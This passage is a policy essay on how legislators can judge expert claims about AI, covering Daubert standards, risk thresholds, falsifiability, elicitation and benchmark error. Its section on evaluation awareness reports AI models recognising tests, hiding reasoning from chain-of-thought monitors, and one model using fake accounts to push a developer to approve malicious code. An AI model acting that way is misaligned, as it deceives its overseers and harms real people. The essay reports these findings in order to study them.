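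Industry had filed about two-thirds of the petitions to EPA. At the Interior Department and the Forest Service, environmental groups had filed half. Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, attributed the difference to who gains from delay, since slowing a logging project helps environmentalists and slowing a pollution rule helps industry. Wagner (2005) later objected more broadly to letting interest groups, rather than the scientific community, decide which studies are sound.

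Much of this criticism applies to the design of the Act more than to the idea of checking whether science is reliable. Petitioners did not have to notify their opponents, they faced no penalty for frivolous complaints, and a political agency decided the outcome. The rules also exempted much of the research that companies submit to get a licence. But one of Wagner's objections applies to any version of regulatory Daubert. Congress passed the environmental laws of the 1970s because people harmed by pollution kept losing lawsuits for lack of proof, and it let regulators act without waiting for that proof. Holding regulators to a courtroom standard of proof would largely undo that choice.

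The two sides also disagree about whether EPA's science was bad, and both cite a 1992 report by an expert panel. Wagner uses it, among other sources, to support her view that EPA does a satisfactory-to-good job of finding and using reliable science. Raul and Dwyer quote its finding that many people thought EPA adjusted its science to fit policy. Both could be right, because the finding Raul and Dwyer quote is about EPA's reputation.

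### A supporter of Daubert who would keep it in court

Bernstein (2015), in *What To Do About Federal Agency Science*, is harder for supporters to dismiss because he believes that Daubert has improved expert evidence in court. He doubted that judges understand science any better than agencies do. He is probably right, but this may matter less than it seems. Fisher, Pascual and Wagner (2015), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies*, examined every court challenge to the science behind EPA's national air quality standards. Over time, EPA began to set out how it would weigh the evidence, which let judges hold it to its own method. Fisher, Pascual and Wagner call the courts a "necessary irritant" that led EPA to reason more carefully, but they warn that these standards are probably a best case. Still, legislators are no more expert than judges, and laypeople can often tell whether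 experts followed a method they announced beforehand.

Bernstein also argued that many critics of agency science really object to how much risk the law tells an agency to tolerate, which is not a scientific question. The atrazine petition supports this claim. He noted that courts exclude speculation about past events, whereas agencies often have to speculate about future risks. This is a good reason not to demand proof of a harm before acting on it. But forecasts are not all equally credible, since some forecasters use methods that other people can check.

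Bernstein made one exception, for hearings in which each side brings its own experts, such as claims for vaccine injuries. He thinks Daubert exists mainly to control the bias that arises when each side picks its own experts. As Schachtman Law's *Professor Bernstein's Critique of Regulatory Daubert* explains, some experts knowingly say what their side wants, others shift their views towards those of whoever pays them, and lawyers pick experts whose views suit the case even if few scientists share them. Agencies, by contrast, have scientists on staff and publish their reasons, which outsiders can criticise. Schachtman, a lawyer, replies that career interests and commitment to a cause can bias people who testify to agencies at least as much as money does.

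Congress does badly by Bernstein's criteria. A committee chair picks the witnesses, AI companies employ many of them, Congress has few scientists of its own, and a committee need not explain why it believed one witness over another. A hearing therefore has most of the features that made Daubert useful in court and few of the protections Bernstein trusts in agencies. His argument against applying Daubert to agencies, if anything, supports applying some form of it to legislatures.

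### How courts review agencies that act on uncertain science

People can challenge an agency's rule in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and judges have had to decide how much scientific certainty an agency needs to avoid that.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged a rule that would cut the lead in petrol to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. The Clean Air Act let EPA act if emissions "will endanger" public health. Lead is poisonous in high enough doses, and about 90% of the lead in the air came from cars. But people also take in lead from food, and some children eat flakes of old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm from petrol. The companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm.

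The court disagreed, five votes to four. It reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law about danger lets EPA act on a significant risk before anyone is hurt. The judges did not demand step-by-step proof of cause and effect at the edge of scientific knowledge, but they did examine the evidence. EPA had reviewed that evidence in three documents, revising its analysis after public comment, and the judges found that it gave the rule a rational basis.

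Seven years later, similar deference helped an agency that wanted to disregard a risk. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), environmentalists challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for telling its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The Commission admitted that this was uncertain, because water might get into the salt beds where it expected to bury the waste. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption 8–0, saying that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. It helped that the Commission had disclosed the uncertainties and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere, for example that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site closed.

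In both cases, the judges wanted the agency to disclose what it did not know and explain its choice. They did not ask for a known error rate or proof that the harm would probably happen.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, under the Chevron doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. *After Chevron* (Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, 2024) points out that the doctrine covered only the meaning of statutes. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) explains that judges still review an agency's policy reasoning under the older "hard look" standard. If the lead case came up today, judges would decide what "will endanger" means without deferring to EPA's view, and would then review the evidence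 about lead much as the D.C. Circuit did.

It is too early to say how much will change in practice. Craig (2025) found that lower courts struck down new agency rules almost 84% of the time, although many of those rules would have been vulnerable anyway. In August 2024, the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld tighter emission limits for chemical plants, according to Stoel Rives' *The Chevron Doctrine's Gone, but the APA Lives On*. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025) expected courts generally to keep deferring to the science.

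The change gives Congress more to do, because an agency that stretches an old statute to cover new AI models now runs a greater risk of losing in court. Barczewski (2024), in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, suggests that Congress may respond by writing more specific statutes or by handing decisions to agencies more explicitly. Legislators writing a specific statute about frontier AI would have to settle more of the technical questions themselves, and they would rely on testimony to do it.

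No court reviews the testimony that legislators hear. When someone challenges an ordinary economic law, judges ask whether a legislature could rationally have passed it, and they do not need to know what evidence a committee heard. Judges look harder at laws that restrict rights such as free speech, which could include some laws on AI, but even then they do not screen the witnesses. In the nuclear waste case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress, the agencies, state legislatures and ultimately the public should decide whether to rely on nuclear power despite the uncertainty. If legislators do not examine an expert's methods, there may be nobody else to do it.

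### How likely does a harm have to be?

A civil jury usually decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. That standard makes sense when a mistake in either direction is about equally bad. For a legislator, regulating needlessly and failing to regulate can do very different amounts of harm, and this affects how sure the legislator needs to be.

Suppose that a rule costs C, that the harm it guards against would cost L, and that the rule would prevent a share r of that loss. If the harm has probability p, the rule saves p × L × r on average. It therefore pays for itself when

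$$p > \frac{C}{L \times r}$$

As a made-up example, take a rule that costs $1 billion and would prevent a fifth of a possible $500 billion loss. It would save $100 billion if the harm came, so it is worth having if the probability is above 1%. The threshold moves a great deal with the cost of the rule and with how well it works:

| Cost of the rule (C) | Share of a $500 billion loss prevented (r) | The rule pays if the harm is more likely than |
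|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0.01% |
| $1 billion | 20% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 10% |
| $60 billion | 20% | 60% |

Legislators who required a harm to be more likely than not would reject the $1 billion rule in the second row even if the harm had a 40% chance of happening. They would give up an average saving of $40 billion to avoid spending $1 billion. The same standard would be too lax for the $60 billion rule, because if the harm had a 55% chance of happening, the rule would cost $5 billion more than it saved on average.

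The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used part of this calculation when they defined risk as probability times consequences. But L and r are usually guesses, and C should include any benefits that the rule delays. The calculation also leaves out that legislators may reasonably want to avoid a catastrophe more than the averages suggest, and that they may be able to wait for better evidence. A big enough L will justify a rule at almost any probability, and nobody can tell a 0.01% risk from a 0.001% risk by listening to a witness.

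Legislators have good reason to borrow the courts' requirement that a witness's method be reliable, but not the requirement that the conclusion be more likely true than not. A weather forecaster who gives a hurricane a 10% chance of hitting a town does not think it will hit. But if storms she rates at 10% hit about one time in ten, her method is good, and people in the town should probably board up their windows. A judge could admit her forecast under Rule 702 because her method is reliable, but a jury would then ask whether the hurricane was more likely than not to hit.

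Even a 1% chance of human extinction would matter enormously to a legislator. Russell's excluded opinion was weak because it had no method behind the numbers it borrowed, regardless of how low they were.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

People who work on AI policy have had a version of this argument since at least 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at possible future harms from AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want strong evidence before governments act. Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it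 adds to that of other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

The formula partly supports them, because a rule that blocks a model from release could be very expensive, and expensive rules need a higher probability of harm. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence because there are no past cases to calibrate against. If so, there is no p to put into the formula. But legislators who do nothing for that reason are still acting as though p were below the threshold.

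Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A good safety record can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after nine successful launches.

Casper and colleagues also cite two earlier debates in which industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They also note that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article with Bommasani had industry ties that it did not disclose.

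These precedents show that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, and lawmakers should be suspicious when it comes from the industry they may regulate. They do not show how often such calls are delaying tactics, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair count would also include false alarms.

Tobacco is also a weaker parallel than climate change. The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, so the doctor who testified a year later was asking for evidence that largely existed. In the climate debate, as with much of AI, the question was whether to act on a forecast. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that ExxonMobil's own researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. This case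 is a good precedent for acting on forecasts whose methods outsiders can check.

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their models, and process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

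The formula also supports this, because process rules usually cost little and so even a small probability of harm can justify them. But Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the cost of unnecessary paperwork negligible. It may be significant for a small developer, and the reports are worth little unless the government employs people who can understand them.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in what AI can do may leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. The dilemma is hardest for rules that are expensive and slow to prepare, since legislators can pass a cheap reporting rule now and repeal it if it proves pointless.

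Bommasani and colleagues quote this passage in the report that Newsom requested around the time of his veto. They count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that people have already observed. For example, they say nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The comparison is a little weak, because physicists understand bombs very well, while they concede that the science of evaluating AI is immature. Evidence can also arrive quickly. In the final version of June 2025, they added that evidence about weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft.

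The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, and four of his co-authors from 2024 also worked on it. The report recommends public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which Casper and colleagues also want. The camps still disagree about how much evidence is needed before adopting rules that restrict the models themselves.

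### Weights instead of a gate

Legislators do not have to rule on admissibility. They can listen to weak evidence and give it little weight.

Suppose legislators think a harm has a 0.5% chance of happening, and that a rule against it is worth having only if the chance is above 1%. A witness then warns them about the harm. If her method produces such warnings four times as often when the danger is real as when it is not, the probability rises to about 2%, and the rule is worth having. If it produces them only 1.2 times as often, the probability rises to about 0.6%, and the rule is still not worth having. Questions about testing, error rates, peer review and acceptance help legislators judge which kind of witness they have.

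Excluding weak testimony would throw away useful information. If a danger has a 0.5% probability, and three witnesses each have independent evidence that is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it is not, their combined evidence raises the probability to about 1.7%. Excluding all three would leave it at 0.5%. If all three relied on the same test, they would count as little more than one witness. Courts sometimes lose evidence in this way. Wagner describes a case in which a judge excluded experts who had pieced together several studies suggesting that the drug Parlodel had caused a stroke, which left the plaintiffs with no evidence of causation.

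Using the Daubert test to exclude testimony in Congress would also require someone to apply it, most likely the committee chair, who already chooses the witnesses. It is safer to let experts speak and use the Daubert factors to decide how much weight to give their claims. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the rule legislators are considering. A thinly supported warning might justify a cheap reporting requirement but fall well short of justifying a ban.

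## When can a claim about what AI can do be tested?

The weight a witness's claim deserves depends partly on whether anyone could find out that it was wrong. The Supreme Court took this part of the Daubert test from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. For example, a single black swan would refute the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans people had counted. A theory that fits every possible observation gives no reason to expect one over another.

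Notturno (2015), in *Falsifiability Revisited*, lists the appeal to Popper among the most controversial aspects of the *Daubert* decision, and notes that Chief Justice Rehnquist admitted in his dissent that he did not know what falsifiability meant. Legislators don't need the philosophy to ask a witness what result would show that the claim is false, and whether anyone has looked for that result. Many claims are easy to test in principle, but no one has seriously tried to refute them.

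### What a claim needs before it can fail

Suppose a witness tells a committee that a new model can do the work of a junior lawyer. An aide gives the model a contract to review, and it misses an important clause. The witness could reply that she meant legal research, that the aide should have let the model look things up, that junior lawyers miss clauses too, that the latest version no longer makes this mistake, or that a practising lawyer would not consider the clause important. Any of these replies might be fair, but if she is free to use all of them, no result can count against her claim.

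A witness can make a claim about what AI can do testable by stating a task, the conditions, a threshold, a date and a judge. The task is what the model has to do, ideally on examples that somebody else picked. The conditions include the tools it may use, how long it may run, how many attempts it gets and how much a person may help. The threshold is the score that counts as success, and it is most informative alongside the score that people get on the same task. The date identifies which version of the model the witness is describing or, for a forecast, sets the deadline. The judge decides whether an answer is right, preferably without knowing which answers came from the model.

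A witness can make a claim testable by making it too narrow to matter. More often, a developer reports a precise test and then draws a much broader conclusion from it.

### Matching the claim to the test

In *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) describe three steps for checking whether a developer's tests support a claim. The first is to identify whether the claim is about a "criterion", which people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or a "construct", which is abstract, such as intelligence. The second is to state the claim in full, for example that model A can serve as a calculator. The third is to look at what the developer tested and decide whether it supports that claim. A high score on an arithmetic test is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

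Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the claim drawn from it, so it depends on the claim as much as on the test. In the longer paper behind the brief, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that nobody validates a test, "but only a principle for making inferences". The brief describes five kinds of validity:

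- **Content validity:** the test covers all the relevant cases.
- **Criterion validity:** scores on the test agree with an established measure, or predict one.
- **Construct validity:** the test measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure, and not something else, such as skill at taking tests.
- **External validity:** the result holds in other settings.
- **Consequential validity:** the evaluation takes account of what happens when people interpret the result and act on it.

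The brief's main example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. The brief considers three claims that people have made based on high scores.

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Verdict of Salaudeen and colleagues | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly supported | Guidance to stop readers from assuming true expertise in these sciences |
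| The model can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields | Needs more evidence | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
| The model has general reasoning abilities that carry over beyond human specialisms | Largely unsupported | More types of reasoning, comparison with other reasoning tests, and tasks outside science |

The claim about multiple-choice questions is well supported because it hardly goes beyond the test. Experts wrote the questions, and the format resembles real examinations. Still, the brief says GPQA has shown that results carry over to other graduate-level assessments, while the paper says this remains unverified until somebody compares GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. The paper's caution seems right, because a model might have learned the answers to these particular questions, or their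 style.

Salaudeen and colleagues call their scoring subjective, and a reasonable person could disagree slightly with some of their verdicts. But GPQA alone does not seem enough to support the claim about general reasoning. The gap between the test and the claim resembles the one in *Joiner* between studies of infant mice and a man's lung cancer. A model may still reason well across many fields, and other tests may show it.

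Legislators can sometimes avoid the argument over what reasoning is. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that if a model's scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predicted its scores on textbook linear algebra, the Olympiad scores would be useful for making that prediction even if nobody agreed on a definition of mathematical reasoning. A health committee could likewise ask whether scores on a medical benchmark predict how many mistakes doctors make when they use the model. A developer would need to have measured both, which is harder than running a benchmark but much easier than defining understanding.

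Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already mentions benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have more obligations. If benchmark scores do not track how dangerous a model is, the law will burden the developers of some safe models and miss some dangerous models.

### Rewriting "graduate-level reasoning"

The brief gives Anthropic's claim that its Claude models show "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" as an example of the language that policymakers have to assess. The phrase has no task, conditions, threshold, date or judge. Here is a version that could turn out to be false:

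> The version of the model on sale on 1 March 2027 will pass the next qualifying examinations that five named universities set for their doctoral students in chemistry, economics, history, mathematics and philosophy. It will sit each paper once, in the time students get, with no internet access. The usual examiners will mark its answers mixed in with the students', and it must reach the normal pass mark in all five subjects.

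If the model fails the philosophy exam, the claim is false, and nobody has to argue about what "reasoning" means. The wording also addresses several of the weaknesses that Salaudeen and colleagues found in GPQA, because the subjects go beyond science, the answers are open-ended, and the exam papers are new, so the model can't repeat old answers. The test would cost little more than the examiners' time.

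Requiring a pass in all five subjects is arbitrary, and a witness could require four instead, as long as she chooses before she sees the results. Passing would not show that the model could do a doctoral student's main job, which is months of research on an unanswered question. A witness who wants to claim that the model can do that job needs a different test.

### Why "it cannot" is harder to establish than "it can"

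A model can do a task if there is some way to get it to do the task, so one clear success is enough to show that it can. "The model cannot do this" is a claim about every prompt, tool and attempt, so one success refutes it, but no number of failures can prove it. The claim is scientific by Popper's standard because it is easy to refute. It is still dangerous for a legislator to rely on, because testers may have made only a few weak attempts to refute it.

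Successes need checking too. A person may have helped, or the answer may have been in the model's training data. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right.

Failures in testing mislead more easily than successes. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task on 2% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent. Testers who try ten times have about an 82% chance of seeing no success, and they could then honestly report that the model failed every time. Someone who tries fifty times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, which may be all he needs if failed attempts have no consequences for him.

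Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance during a test. Testers can allow more attempts, write better prompts, connect the model to software tools, give it more computing time or train it further on the task. They also need to deal with refusals, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that cannot answer. If testers do any of this poorly, a capable model can look harmless.

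The results of even a strong testing effort go out of date. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power when it answers. The same model may therefore do things months after its release that testers could not get it to do before. New models also arrive quickly. In the year before the report's publication in February, the length of coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour.

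It is also risky to infer from an AI system's failure at an easy task that it can't do harder ones. Bengio and colleagues noted that systems able to answer expert-level science questions still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

Developers themselves have had trouble proving a negative. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A senator could easily take this to mean that the models can help build such weapons, but failing to rule out a capability is a weaker finding than demonstrating one. That weaker finding may well be enough to justify the extra safeguards.

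A claim that a model "cannot" do something is more honest if the witness describes who tried, with which version of the model and what tools, for how many hours, and how far they got. Another team can then repeat the work or put in more effort. Without these details, a legislator can conclude at most that somebody tried something and it did not work.

### When models recognise a test

Testing a model's behaviour also assumes that it will behave in use roughly as it did in the test. This assumption is weaker when a model recognises that it may be under test, which is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

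The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

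A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, and Anthropic has tried to measure how often models do act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, describes the method in the company's system card, the document it publishes about a model's tests. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that treating the situation as a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

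The 43% and the 96% measure different things on different tests, so they do not conflict, but neither is enough to correct a test result. cheema finds Anthropic's account of the 43% confusing and complains that the company says little or nothing about how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The second complaint matters more to a legislator. If awareness influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, a legislator needs to know whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

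During one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model's reasoning often described its targets as simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

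Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. This advice is convincing because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones during a test could make the same mistake outside the test.

Good behaviour under test is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. Testers could run the same task with and without signs that it is a test. If the model behaves the same way both times, awareness probably has little effect on its behaviour in that task, though testers can never be sure they have removed every sign.

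Reading what a model writes is also a less dependable check than it used to be. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down its working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also take into account that it is being tested without showing this in its text.

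*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) assesses studies on content, construct and external validity, and includes under external validity whether a study tested for evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested. If a study's evidence is insufficient on any one of the three, the claim counts as speculative, however strong the rest is. This rule is sensible for claims about how a model will behave in use, but it would be too strict for many claims about what a model can do. A model that writes working attack code has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

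### Claims that only the developer can test

A claim can be falsifiable even if only one company can check it. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in spring 2026, so researchers without access could not repeat the company's tests. Lawmakers who heard claims about Mythos's capabilities could have them checked only by people to whom Anthropic had given access.

Outsiders can confirm some claims without access to the model. If a developer says its model found a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maintainers can check that the flaw is real. They cannot check whether the model found it without human help, how many false alarms came with it, or whether an older public model would have found it too. Testers with access to the model can investigate all of this by running it on their own tasks, counting its failures and comparing it with older models. Even they cannot easily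 establish what it cannot do, for the reasons above.

The AI Security Institute probably had the chance to test the spring model this way. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1 in September. The institute then tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Over those few months, whether outsiders could check a claim about "Mythos" before release depended on which version the witness meant.

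The version matters because test results for one version do not reliably hold for another. By Anthropic's own measure, awareness of testing influenced choices in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. When a company describes its newest model, a committee should ask who outside the company has tested that exact version, whether those testers could use it freely, and which of the company's claims they tried to reproduce. If nobody outside has tested it, the claims may still be true, but the committee has only the company's word for them.

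### Forecasts

Testers can check a capability claim as soon as they get the model, but they can check some forecasts only by waiting. If a witness predicts that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon by 2030, no one can settle the prediction before then unless it comes true sooner. Until then, a committee can only write down the exact wording and the deadline, and decide in advance what would count as using AI.

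Other forecasts can be checked before their deadline, usually because they extend a trend. In a made-up example, a witness says in December that within a year models will complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. She bases this on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. It is now 20 hours and doubles every four months, which implies 40 hours by April and 80 by August. If the figure in August is 45, the trend behind her forecast has failed, and the committee knows it four months early. If the figure is 80, her forecast looks better, though growth could still slow before December.

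A forecast that depends on several steps can also be tested along the way. In 2023, Dario Amodei told senators that AI might soon fill in the missing steps in making biological weapons. In principle, testers could check every year which of those steps the newest models could fill in. They could not check in this way whether more people would then carry out attacks.

Some forecasts can never be shown false, however long anyone waits. Alan Turing's warning that machines would take control, which Russell cited at the same hearing, has no date, so it could be confirmed but never refuted. The word "could" has a similar effect, because a claim that something could happen may be true even if it never does. Russell's excluded opinion in the Musk case, that the risks of AI could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately, includes both "could" and a condition. If no catastrophe comes,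 its defenders can always say that somebody dealt with the risks adequately. Reassurances can be just as hard to test. Robert Atkinson's remark to the House roundtable that AI was not going to kill us could be proved false only by AI killing everyone, which would leave nobody to record the error.

A single outcome cannot refute a probability estimate, such as the hurricane forecaster's 10%. Lawmakers can judge whether a witness's estimates are accurate only by comparing a long run of them with what happened.

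A warning can be true even if it can't be tested, and some of the most important warnings are about what will happen if lawmakers don't act. If a witness persuades Congress to prevent a disaster, her forecast will never be confirmed. But she can usually name an earlier sign that should appear if she is right and the rules stay the same, such as a particular kind of misbehaviour becoming more common in tests over the next two years. She can also say how much she would lower her estimate if that sign didn't appear.

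## Can an expert's claims about AI have a known error rate?

One of the Daubert factors concerns error rates, because a witness can make a testable claim using a method that often gives wrong answers. The researchers in *Gissantaner* could check their DNA program against known samples, but nobody has a comparable set of known answers about what a frontier model can do. Lawmakers can still learn something about the likely size of the error, though how they do so depends on the kind of claim. A capability claim usually rests on a test, which may have measured the capability badly. A forecast rests on somebody's judgement, and the best guide to its reliability is how that person's earlier forecasts turned out.

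### How far off a measurement can be

METR has published detailed estimates of the error in its time horizons. To calculate a horizon, it takes about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long each would take a skilled person. A model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

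In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 in March after fixing a bug. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The test set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once, so few tasks were hard enough to show the limits of its ability.

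Some of the error comes from choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates how much the main ones matter for recent models:

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Other reasonable curves lower it by up to 35% |
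| Including tasks that are publicly available | Little for most models, but Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to about 7 without them |
| Errors in the human times | Correcting for them might lower it by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

The published interval covers only the first of these. The others mostly push the figure down, though usually not outside the interval. In one of METR's checks, the analyst counted Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The perfect record on easy tasks made the curve fall more steeply, so a better performance produced a lower score.

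The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. The author could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the slope.

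Equal doublings of a time horizon may not be equal gains in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is also unreliable over short periods. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly better. A witness can use time horizons to show that AI has improved quickly over several years, but they are poor evidence that one company's new model is better than another's.

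METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November and reported that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### One model, two scores

A margin of error does not account for how the testers set up the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with another in November 2026. Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score needed a special setup.

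ARC Prize had seen the same difference in September with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and explains it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% without the adapter and 99.9% with it. At the "medium" reasoning setting, the scores were 38.6% and 98.4%.

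Both scores are correct. The higher score is the better answer to whether AI can solve these puzzles. The standard setup gives a fairer comparison between companies because every model gets the same treatment. Since a witness can quote whichever score suits the argument, lawmakers should ask for the highest and lowest scores anyone has obtained with the same model, and what changed between them.

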